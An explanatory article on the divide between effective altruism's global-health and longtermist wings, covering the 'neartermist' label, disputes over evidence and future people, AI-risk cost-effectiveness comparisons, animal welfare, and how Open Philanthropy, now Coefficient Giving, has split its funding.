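# Neartermism and the split between the global-health and longtermist wings of effective altruism

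## Who are the "neartermists", and is the name fair?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research project that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to help others as much as possible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it at Oxford around 2010. MacAskill's 2019 definition, quoted in DoraHacks' *Three Futures of Effective Altruism* (2026), is working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then using the answer to improve the world. The definition doesn't specify whom to help or when, and much of the movement's internal argument is about those questions. The philosopher Alice Crary, who is hostile to the movement, describes its early focus in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) as poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms.

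GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is the organisation most closely tied to the poverty work. Its staff study the evidence behind health programmes in poor countries, estimate how much good each one does per dollar, and recommend those that do the most. The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. In 2021 Alexander Berger, an early GiveWell employee, estimated that giving to its top charities was about ten times as valuable as giving cash to the world's poorest people. In one recent year GiveWell raised $415 million and directed $397 million.

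Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live are still to come, so a small change in the odds of a good future could affect far more lives than any health programme. Longtermists therefore worry most about existential risks, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for risks of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. Possible sources include engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

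Some people who were in the movement early on remember a gradual shift rather than the pivot from malaria nets to AI that is often described. Global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future were all themes of the first EA Summit, in 2013. Already in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had written that philanthropy against global catastrophes looked like a relatively high-potential cause. GiveWell was then running a side project, GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities beyond its usual range. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It is now the largest EA funder, and it has supported work on AI risk since 2015, according to Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024).

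The message to newcomers changed more sharply. MacAskill already held longtermist views in 2012, but early participants recall little or nothing about them in the movement's first introductory books and talks. Later the careers organisation 80,000 Hours became openly longtermist, as did much of the introductory material. Longtermists already had a name by then, and people who had kept supporting bed nets and campaigns against battery cages were now on the other side of a divide.

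### From "short-termism" to "Global Health and Wellbeing"

Open Philanthropy faced the naming problem first because it had two portfolios to label. Berger, who led the present-day one, said in 2021 that the staff had slipped into calling it "short-termism", purely by contrast with longtermism. He thought that word was "even more of a slur" than its replacement, "neartermism", which he considered a very marginal improvement. The staff then brainstormed alternatives and surveyed people inside and outside the organisation. "Global Health and Wellbeing" did best, and "evident impact" finished about third. Berger saw the appeal of "evident impact" because it pointed to feedback and learning, but he wanted a name for what the work tries to maximise, and feedback is only a means to that.

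Holden Karnofsky gave the public explanation in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, published in June 2021 when Berger became co-CEO. He wrote that "near-termism" gave the inaccurate impression that the work does not value future generations. He then described what he saw as the real differences, none of which implies that future people count for less than people alive today. Berger's team gives more weight to evidence, precedent and track record. It expects recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some key premises of longtermist work may stay unclear for decades. It judges a grant by the health or wellbeing it adds, while the longtermist team judges a grant by how much it raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

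"Global Health and Wellbeing" works well enough as the title of a budget, but it doesn't provide a word for someone who holds the outlook. It is also imprecise, because the portfolio in 2021 included criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and because longtermists also favour global wellbeing. People continued to use the old nickname, "neartermist".

### The case against the label

The name "neartermist" was the subject of two threads in spring 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. David Reinstein (2022) started the first, *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, in April. Nathan Young started the second in May, doubting in its title that anyone wanted the moniker.

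Reinstein argued that it is bad practice to name everyone outside a movement by negating the positive word in the movement's own name, as when opponents of a "pro-life" campaign are called "anti-life". He also thought the label was inaccurate, because it suggests that neartermists value future lives less simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for a little over a third of a life saved today. Berger had already said that this kind of discounting seemed to have few defenders and that he did not endorse it. Even so, the label misled one participant in the discussion under Reinstein's post, who guessed that all neartermists must have a high discount rate. Another had to explain that in EA such rates are "virtually unheard of".

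Some people do discount the future for practical reasons, because they doubt that money spent now can do much for people in 2200, or that those people will exist. That judgement about what donors can achieve is different from valuing future people less, and the difference matters because longtermism has been defined in more than one way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves once suggested a minimal definition, on which the value of an outcome is the same no matter when it occurs. MacAskill thought this too broad, since he wanted a word for the project of promoting good long-term outcomes. As Reinstein remarked, nearly everyone in EA would be a longtermist by Greaves's definition. By MacAskill's, someone who cares about the year 3000 as much as about 2030 might still not be a longtermist, for instance because they doubt that anyone can influence events so far off. "Neartermist" suggests a person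 who rejects Greaves's claim, but most of the people it covers accept that claim and reject some other part of the case for longtermism.

The name also fits the timescales poorly. In the thread's highest-voted comment, Peter Wildeford noted that some longtermists working on AI fear total doom within 15 years, while supposed neartermists back deworming or charter cities, which take 20 to 50 years to pay off. Reinstein answered that longtermists care about those 15 years because extinction would cut off everything after them, and that 50 years is not long by EA standards. His answer describes the longtermist argument correctly, but not everyone who works on AI risk. Neel Nanda replied that he works on AI risk and cares a lot about harm to people alive today.

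Stephen Clare's objection was that the category itself is a poor one. He wrote that finding a word for everything in EA that isn't longtermism is like finding a word for all cats that aren't black. The group would have to include poverty relief, animal welfare, metascience (research on how science works), mental health and the YIMBY campaign to get more housing built. These causes differ in whether they help humans or animals and in how certain their results are. Clare advised dropping the umbrella term and naming the causes. Several people in Young's thread agreed, and one compared the label to "nant", a word for everything that is not a plant.

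In the main reply, a commenter called Arepo argued that when a belief is widespread enough, as longtermism arguably is within EA, it is useful to have a word for people who reject it, and that English has many such words, such as "atheist", "anarchist" and "moral antirealist". Michael Townsend, a researcher at the donor organisation Giving What We Can, added that people would not have adopted "neartermist" if they did not find it useful, and that Open Philanthropy's structure was divided along the same line. Denise Melchin was content with the word and suspected it sounded negative only because longtermism was predominant.

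Arepo's examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Arepo drew. Atheists do deny the belief that "atheist" negates, but "neartermist" implies a preference for the near term as such, which most of the people it describes do not have. Townsend preferred "non-longtermist", roughly because it avoids that false suggestion. One commenter feared that "non-longtermist" would make longtermism sound like the default position in EA. Michael Dickens thought the opposite, because the view that needs a special name is the unusual one. Other suggestions in Young's thread included "EA Classic", "current welfarists" and "non prophets", but none caught on. So "neartermist" survives as shorthand for the people and organisations whose work is aimed at humans and animals alive now or soon. It does little harm in that use, but it is unfair as a description of what they believe about future people.

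### "Longtermism" gives way to "global catastrophic risks"

Longtermists were meanwhile growing uneasy about their own name. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for talking about the danger directly, so that the debate would be about whether everyone might die soon rather than about the far future. Claire Zabel (2023) made a fuller case in *EA and Longtermism*. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that tried to bring more people into longtermist work, and she thought the word was putting some of them off. It requires a good deal of abstract philosophy and connotes "sustainability and far-off concerns", which is misleading if the danger is imminent. A recruiter could instead say that you and your loved ones might literally die. Zabel did not want to abolish either "EA" or "longtermism", and she conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people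 doing valuable work on existential risk had first arrived through EA.

Several organisations changed their labels around this time. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", arguing that AI and biological threats "aren't only 'long-term' issues" and could kill many people in the near future. The team behind its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Giving What We Can renamed a cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The Longtermism Fund, which it had launched with the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy in August 2022, became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

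Global catastrophic risks include more than existential ones. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page applies the term to anything that could do severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Humanity could recover from such a collapse, so it need not be existential.

This was the core of Tom Barnes's objection in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (November 2023). For a longtermist, a disaster that kills everybody is far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, after which the survivors rebuild. A label that covers both obscures this difference. It also obscures how much depends on the quality of the future if humanity does survive. On Barnes's illustrative numbers, lifting the future from 1 percent of its potential to 100 percent is worth 99 times as much as lifting it from nothing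 to 1 percent. The label also leaves out longtermist projects that have little to do with catastrophe, such as institutional reform.

Barnes expected the new wording to attract money and people, which he saw as a benefit. But he guessed that the change was made almost entirely for public relations, which bothered him. He felt it was "somewhat deceptive" to sell people on a cause for one reason while privately wanting them to join for another, especially because the movement had only just finished promoting MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*.

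The people he was describing mostly disputed the motive. Zabel pointed out that she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, long before the renamings. Townsend said Giving What We Can wanted a heading that donors could support for different reasons, whether to protect future generations or people alive today. An AI safety researcher posting as Vanessa replied that she was not a longtermist and that the broader coalition was real. These answers are fairly convincing about Open Philanthropy and the cause area, but less so about the fund. Giving What We Can told donors that the transition and renaming made no material change to the fund's grantmaking, and after the renaming its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page still described the purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". In that case, at least, the name changed while the grants and the rationale stayed the same, which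 is close to what Barnes had complained of.

### The names in use in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation's programmes became funds that outside donors can join, each built around a specific cause. That is roughly what Clare had recommended. A month earlier, Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) had announced that its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme would now be called "Navigating Transformative AI". One of the lesser reasons given was the principle of "saying what you're for, not what you're against", which seems close to Reinstein's view.

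Coefficient Giving still uses "Global health and wellbeing" as the name for its work on present-day causes, as in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), but the term no longer excludes work on AI. A call for proposals in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), titled "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI", offers $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect people's health, particularly in poorer countries. The term also still covers both humans and animals. When Open Philanthropy (2024) posted its annual report to the EA Forum, a reader objected that it gave no breakdown between the two.

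The longtermist side still uses the term "global catastrophic risks". Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund, since renamed the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, is closing in 2026, according to its page. People still use the older terms in conversation. The EA Forum's *Global health and wellbeing* topic page still lists "short-termism", "neartermism" and "non-longtermism" as alternatives, with a warning that some people find them misleading. One commenter on a late-2025 post titled *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* referred to "shortermists".

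## What do the two wings disagree about?

In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a 2021 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Berger said that the disagreement had more to do with "epistemics, and how to reason under uncertainty" than with values. Four disagreements are often confused with one another: how much future people count, how far donors should trust thin evidence, whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of a grant, and how much animals count. The disagreement about animals is mainly within the present-day wing.

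### Lives that may never begin

Almost nobody in either wing thinks a life matters less because it comes later, but there is more disagreement about whether it is good to add a life at all. If humanity died out next year, eight billion people would die and far more would never be born. On the "total view" in population ethics, only the sum of wellbeing matters, so the missing lives are a loss just as the deaths are. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing.

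The two wings don't divide neatly on this question. Berger thought the person-affecting view had crazy implications, though he gave some weight to the everyday intuition that future people should live better lives, whether or not there are more of them. Karnofsky, who led the longtermist portfolio while Berger led the other one, admitted to "very mixed feelings" about treating an extra good life as equal to a premature death prevented, in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The philosopher Stefan Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that caring about far-future people as much as about our contemporaries would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful, but he still concludes that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

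A strict rule of counting only those alive today would also be awkward for the present-day wing. A commenter on Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) noted that farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years. Farmers don't move hens out of cages partway through their lives, so a cage-free pledge changes the housing of later flocks, and nearly all the hens that benefit have not yet hatched when the donor pays for the campaign.

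In a comment under Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill distinguished longtermism, on which protecting future generations should be one of several key moral priorities, from strong longtermism, on which it should be *the* key priority. Someone who funds bed nets can consistently accept the weaker claim. Berger was very sympathetic to a stronger idea, that most of what matters morally lies in the far future. But he was much less sure that this should guide anyone's actions, because our ability to reason about the far future and influence it may be quite limited.

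### Evidence and feedback

Berger began his positive case by arguing that donors today can save many lives, change harmful policies, learn from mistakes as they go, and later plausibly say that the world is different because of them.

Berger's best example of learning came from farm animal welfare. Campaigners pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and the early campaigns visibly worked. Donors responded by giving more than ten times as much money. He credited this increase with a large part of the farm animal movement's impact over the previous decade, and it would not have happened if nobody had been able to see the first victories. Feedback can also reveal failure. Open Philanthropy was then funding criminal justice reform in the United States, and Berger said that if the prison population had grown after five years, the staff would have had to ask whether the programme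 was working. A randomised trial can show whether bed nets treated with a new insecticide work better than nets treated with one that mosquitoes have become resistant to. He didn't think any one of these gains was necessarily enormous, but he expected them to compound.

Wiblin replied that longtermist projects vary a lot in this respect. People doing technical safety work on existing AI systems can see fairly quickly whether they have fixed the fault they were working on. Berger agreed, called that work "awesome", and added that longtermists could also track their hiring and intellectual progress. But he remained wary of any plan that requires humanity to get things right the first time. Wiblin's point is good but limited. A hen outside a cage is the result the donor wanted, whereas an AI model that follows instructions better is only a sign, and perhaps a weak one, that the chance of catastrophe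 has fallen.

Berger also argued that longtermist work had little room for more money. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was well under its budget in 2021 "because they don't know where to put the money". That shortage of funding opportunities has since ended, and Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes its AI work as scaling rapidly. The argument from feedback has held up better, as the same post gives GiveWell's "stronger feedback loops" as one reason for the $1 billion.

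Both arguments reflected a way of thinking that Berger considered the main source of his disagreement with longtermists. Karnofsky had described it in 2014 as "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker writes down a chain of assumptions, multiplies them through and acts on the answer, whereas a cluster thinker weighs many separate arguments and rules of thumb and never lets one decide the matter, however large its implications would be if it were right. Both may want to maximise expected value. But the case for longtermism depends on one very large number, the size of the future, and a cluster thinker can refuse to stake everything on that case even without finding a flaw in the reasoning.

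Both wings sometimes rely on thin evidence. Berger's own portfolio included a $17.5 million grant to Target Malaria, a consortium trying to engineer a gene that could make a malaria-carrying mosquito species collapse, which nobody could test in a trial beforehand. Even the estimates for established health programmes are uncertain. GiveWell (2017) explains that it doesn't take its own cost-effectiveness estimates literally, because they depend on rough data, educated guesses and value judgments, such as how much extra income is worth as much as averting a death. In 2011 its staff checked a widely used published estimate and found errors that had thrown the figure off by a factor of about 100. This shows that such estimates can be badly wrong, but also that people can check them and find the errors.

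### Cluelessness

Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the problem that an action's long-run effects may be so uncertain, and so much larger than its immediate effects, that nobody can say whether it does good or harm. Berger illustrated it with an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose that 10,000 years ago you saved your neighbour's life. Having one more person to farm, trade and come up with ideas moved history forward by perhaps a millionth of a year. Because the world's population has grown so much, this might mean a hundred more people alive today. Most of the good you did would then come from an effect you could not have imagined.

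Berger conceded that cluelessness "cuts against basically everything", bed nets as well as longtermism. Saving lives and raising incomes probably speeds up innovation, which might help humanity survive or might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He said he wasn't confident that the net effect was positive. A donor can decide to count only the effects they can foresee, but then a longtermist will ask why the others don't matter. Berger took cluelessness only as a reason to be more humble and more sympathetic to people who don't want to make big concentrated bets.

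Berger pressed longtermists on whether their work helped or did harm. The physicist Michael Nielsen had suggested that one of the largest effects of EA's worries about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and so speed up the technology EA feared. Berger thought this showed how well-meant warnings could backfire, though he didn't claim that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

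Berger was most critical of projects that try to improve the far future through something vague, such as better judgment in government. Wiblin thought it intuitive that leaders who foresee the consequences of their actions blunder into fewer wars, although he conceded that they might also take more risks. Berger wanted to see evidence for the link. He noted that the United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would defend Taiwan, and that China might be more likely to invade if it could better predict the answer. He was glad that people worked directly on AI and pandemics. But he doubted that those who didn't would help the future more by promoting "societal judgment" than by making people healthier and richer, which donors at least know how to do.

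### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows where these disagreements matter. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* reports that the organisation directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the programmes to save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* reports average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024, ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives.

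Suppose a donor instead spends the $1 billion on preventing a disaster that would kall all 8 billion people alive. To save 200,000 lives on average, the money has to cut the probability of the disaster by 1 in 40,000 (200,000 divided by 8 billion). If a trillion future lives also depend on humanity's survival, and the donor counts them equally, a cut of about 1 in 5 million is enough.

Neither input is fixed. GiveWell (2021) warns that the next life usually costs more to save than the average one, because the best opportunities get money first. At $8,000 per life, the break-even risk reduction, counting only people alive today, falls to 1 in 64,000. The estimate of a trillion future people is much less certain. A podcast interview with David Thorstad on evidence, uncertainty and existential risk raises the question of whether to base such figures on how many people the universe could hold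 or on ordinary population forecasts. The two methods give very different answers.

The harder problem is that nobody can observe a cut of 1 in 40,000 in extinction risk. Researchers can compare child deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but they have no second world to compare with ours. If the world survives, the donor learns almost nothing about whether the money helped. So the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate such a reduction well enough to act on it.

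Counting future lives makes the required reduction in risk 125 times smaller, but it also makes the result more fragile. If lowering the risk by 1 in 5 million does as much good as saving 200,000 lives, then accidentally raising it by the same amount does as much harm. An effect that small could easily be in either direction, which is Berger's worry.

### Does AI risk need longtermism?

On these figures, a large enough cut in the risk beats bed nets even if future people count for nothing. Several people based an argument on this possibility in 2022. In April, Alexander proposed that longtermism and "thoughtful short-termism" rarely recommend different things, because the main dangers are close. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell-style charities. That works out at roughly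 $1 billion for a cut of 1 in 30,000, close to the break-even point above. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million.

Zabel applied the same idea to recruitment. When transformative AI seemed remote, she argued, people did need some concern for the far future before they would work on it. Faster AI progress and the COVID-19 pandemic had changed that. If longtermists woke up with no memory of their movement and heard the evidence about AI, she doubted they would reinvent longtermist philosophy as the best way to persuade others. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed about the philosophy in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

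Lifland was suspicious of the claim that people should do the same work whether or not they care about future people, because it seemed too convenient. In August 2022 he tested the claim with rough numbers, counting only people alive today.

| Use of the money | Cost per life or equivalent | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | The target of a proposed fund: a cut of 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion |
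| AI risk | $375 | $100 million a year for 30 years removes a hundredth of a 10 percent risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | About ten times as effective as global health |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | An optimistic reading of a much higher published estimate |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40 percent risk of a war that kills 5 billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

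AI safety is estimated to be 12 times as cost-effective as global health, but Lifland called them approximately equal because he thought estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He concluded that existential risk was a reasonable priority for someone who ignores future people, but not an obvious one.

His critics mostly thought his comparison favoured existential risk work too much. One objected to the figure in the top row because it came from a discussion of what donors *should* be willing to pay. A proposal that GiveWell fund only programmes that save a life for $500 would not show that any such programmes exist. The forum user Linch, who had suggested the fund, defended the comparison as not clearly wrong, but admitted that much of his intuition about the numbers came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking", whereas GiveWell's figures rest on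 years of work.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that spending on existential risk has diminishing returns. The first $1 billion might be very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades, and he guessed that money added at that point would do 10 to 100 times less good. A strict neartermist could then easily prefer malaria nets. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought the available grants would reduce AI risk by much less than Lifland had assumed, and Berger was also sceptical. Moskovitz, whose money was at stake, said an advantage of 4 to 20 times was no "slam dunk".

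Most people alive today will die of other causes within a century, so a disaster late in the century would kill fewer of them than the table assumes. This correction is small if the danger is ten years away but large if it is eighty. Extinction would also end factory farming, so preventing extinction looks less valuable to anyone who ignores the future but counts animals.

The effect of counting future people is clearest for biological risk. The published estimate behind Lifland's $1,000 was that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, which he put at 3 percent this century. That comes to $104,000 per present life, before he adjusted it for optimism. At that price, $1 billion saves about 9,600 people alive today, a twentieth of the number it would save through GiveWell's charities. If the trillion future lives count, it saves 1.2 million, six times as many as the charities would.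 For AI, Lifland's estimate beats the charities whether or not future lives count, so the argument that no philosophy is needed works best there.

MacAskill objected that even where the two outlooks agree, the agreement is fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined to save their own lives might drift away. They might also come to want AI sooner, since someone who cares only about people alive now has a lot to gain from a technology that could cure their diseases, and might accept a small risk of extinction to get it quickly. A longtermist would have more reason to wait until it was safer. The two outlooks also disagree about bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation, which do little for most people alive today but might preserve humanity's future.

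Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people don't reason like this, and wouldn't do a calculation to choose between stopping something that might kill their families and giving chickens bigger cages. His own view rested on a simple feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that saying so openly in a pitch would be more honest than implying that future people made no difference.

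A person can work on AI risk without being a longtermist, and many do. But for someone who doesn't count future people, whether AI risk should rank ahead of malaria depends on guesses about how much the work reduces the risk. *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* similarly argues that people don't need longtermism to support work on global catastrophes, but that it clearly affects how high a funder ranks that work.

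### Animals against people

The table also raises a dispute that has little to do with the far future. It puts animal welfare ahead of global health by a factor of ten, which depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters relative to a person's. A commenter on Lifland's post said that the estimate Lifland used sets this weight in proportion to the number of neurons, which the commenter considered close to the most pessimistic plausible assumption. The commenter argued that chickens react to the conditions in factory farms much as humans would, so their suffering may matter about as much. Another commenter gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, while acknowledging that most people find this too high, and calculated that corporate campaigns for chickens were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

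From 7 to 13 October 2024, the EA Forum asked its users whether an additional $100 million would do more good for animals than for global health (Toby Tremlett, 2024, *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*). Voters placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). The 564 votes averaged 0.70.

Anyone on the forum could vote, so the poll did not measure the views of the present-day wing alone. MacAskill voted 0.32, and Neel Nanda, who works on AI risk, voted 0. The forum user weeatquince (2024), in *weeatquince's Quick takes*, suspected that animal advocates had more reason to vote, because their organisations are shorter of money and stood to gain if opinion shifted. Others gave the result more weight, because global health is the older and more familiar cause and its supporters could have been expected to defend it. For some people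 the choice was also about where they belonged. One participant, quoted on the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* page, leaned towards animals but felt slightly uncomfortable saying so, because they had always felt more "at home" among global health people.

The wording of the question also matters, because it asked about an *extra* $100 million. Farmed animals receive far less money than global health, so a voter could want the next $100 million to go to hens and still want most of the total to go to people. Giving in the movement still favours people by a wide margin, according to *The EA community still donates far more to global health causes than animal welfare*, although a commenter there pointed out that a few large donors account for most of the money.

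Much of the argument during the week was about how to compare animal and human suffering. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had published estimates that put animal pain on the same scale as human ill health. It matched written descriptions of different intensities of animal pain with descriptions of human conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study, then used the loss of healthy life given for those conditions. In the *Discussion thread animal welfare vs global health debate*, one participant called this comparison the core question and said it deserved a much longer analysis by biologists, animal behaviour experts and human health experts working together.

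## How has the largest funder divided its money?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has spent heavily on both sides of these disputes without settling them. Its policy is worldview diversification, which means splitting a budget among several plausible worldviews instead of giving all of it to the one that scores highest. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about morality, facts and method that favours one kind of giving.

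In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described the three worldviews it was weighing. Under the long-termist worldview, a grant's value depends on how much it improves the odds of good long-run outcomes for civilisation. Under the "near-termist, human-centric" worldview, it depends on how much the grant improves human lives over a shorter period, and animals have no weight. The "near-termist, animal-inclusive" worldview has the same short horizon, but a fish, bird or mammal generally counts as at least 1 percent as important as a human.

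### Why not use one yardstick?

Open Philanthropy could instead have scored every grant in the same unit and funded the best. It expected this to put practically all its money behind a single worldview, and used the example of chickens to explain why.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chicken counts 1 percent as much as a human, and a 50 percent chance that it counts for nothing. On average, a chicken then counts 0.5 percent as much. Suppose also that a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves 1,000 chicken-years, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one human year by an equivalent amount. The dollar spent on chickens is then worth five improved human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on people. On these averages, the donor would give everything to chickens, despite the 50 percent chance that they don't count at all.

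The result also depends on which unit of value is held fixed. If it is a human life, even 10 percent confidence in the animal-inclusive view directs a great deal of money to chickens. If it is a chicken's life, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and 10 percent confidence in the human-centric view directs nearly everything to people. Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to fix the value of a human life but knew of no clear principle for doing so. The calculation was also circular. Some people leave animals out because they distrust rough numerical guesses about moral weight, and averaging such guesses assumes that their distrust is mistaken.

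Separate budgets also protect unusually good opportunities. In Open Philanthropy's example, a treatment for a rare disease improves 2 million years of human life for $1 million. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant, but two human years per dollar is still below the figure of five for hens. A funder that compared all grants on one scale would reject the treatment, but would fund it immediately if it had a budget reserved for people. Open Philanthropy also worried that a funder that worked only on farm animals would have little to teach other donors and few staff ready to work on anything else if it changed its mind.

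The update predicted that long-termist work would get at least 50 percent of the available capital. About 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Policy and science would each get at least $50 million a year. Farm animal welfare would keep its existing commitment, but whether it would grow was "a very open question". The staff could only recommend a split, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

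### Two chief executives, then one

By 2021 the three worldviews had become two portfolios. When Berger became co-CEO that June, Karnofsky kept biosecurity, AI risk and the effort to recruit people to long-term causes, including through EA. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Both reported directly to the board, and each side kept its own standard for judging grants. Helping people and helping farm animals had fallen under separate worldviews in 2018 but now shared a portfolio and an executive.

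The arrangement lasted two years. Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would work only on AI and that Emily Oehlsen would take over Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024.

Berger, who had led the present-day side, was now in charge of the whole organization, but its funding shifted toward the longtermist side. An internal review that began in late 2022 concluded that extra money should go to global catastrophic risks (GCR), if the staff could find good enough grants. In March 2024, Berger said the plan was to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years and cut support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. The collapse of FTX had removed another large funder of GCR work, so stronger projects than before were going unfunded. Progress in AI had also raised Berger's estimate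 of what was at stake. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled that he had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

Another reason, unrelated to anyone's view of the future, was that Open Philanthropy had less money. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of Meta's share price, and had recovered only half the loss by early 2024. Berger thought that GHW grants were similar to one another in cost-effectiveness, while GCR grants varied widely, with some far above the funder's minimum standard and some far below. If so, raising the standard slightly when money is short would disqualify many GHW grants but few GCR grants. Lowering it when the funder gets richer would let many GHW grants qualify again, which helps to explain what happened to GiveWell in 2026.

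### The funding bar

The funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving states its Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) bar as a multiple. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or the grant must buy a year of healthy life for every $100. This values a year of healthy life at $100,000 of extra income for people at that income level.

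The scale assumes that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year scores 100x. To meet a 1,000x bar, a grant must do ten times as much good per dollar as that.

The bar, meaning the benefit per dollar a grant needed to qualify, was about 1,000x in 2022–23. It then rose to roughly 2,100x, or just under $50 per healthy year, because assets had fallen, the split between portfolios had shifted and the staff had found better grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported a small cut to 2,000x that December and a rise of about 50 percent in Good Ventures' available assets over two years. Coefficient Giving halved the bar to 1,000x in July 2026.

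GiveWell uses a different scale, based on multiples of its own benchmark, and tries to set its threshold so that it can fund every opportunity above it. In 2026 it cut the threshold from 8x to 6x. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the cut may lead to about $90 million in grants that year that GiveWell might not otherwise have made.

### Converting one scale into the other

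How much Coefficient Giving should give to GiveWell's recommendations depends on how the two organisations' scales for rating grants compare. In 2025, Coefficient Giving revised that comparison by 44 percent in GiveWell's favour, mostly because of an exercise in which each organisation's researchers assessed the other's grants.

In 2022 Coefficient Giving's estimates of cost-effectiveness were 1.18 times GiveWell's for the same grants, so its staff scaled up GiveWell's figures by that factor. In a new sample in 2025, the two organisations' estimates were still close for GiveWell's grants. But for Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of which funded policy campaigns or research, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times. GiveWell's researchers are more sceptical about assumptions such as how often a policy campaign succeeds. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight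 to both sets of researchers and raised the factor from 1.18 to 1.6.

The rest came from health. Compared with GiveWell, Coefficient Giving places 25 percent more weight on health relative to income. It had assumed that half the benefit of GiveWell's grants came through health, which gives an average weight of 1.125 (half at 1.25 and half at 1). It later raised the health share to 77 percent, which gives 1.1925. The whole revision is then:

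(1.6 / 1.18) × (1.1925 / 1.125) ≈ 1.356 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

After the change, 9x on GiveWell's scale equalled roughly 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's, right at the bar. Under the old conversion, 9x would have equalled only about 1,390x, and the comparison would have counted against the new funding. The revision is reasonable, since a funder has reason to doubt generous estimates of its own projects. But it is imprecise, because different researchers had looked at different grants and the staff could not isolate why the disagreement had grown.

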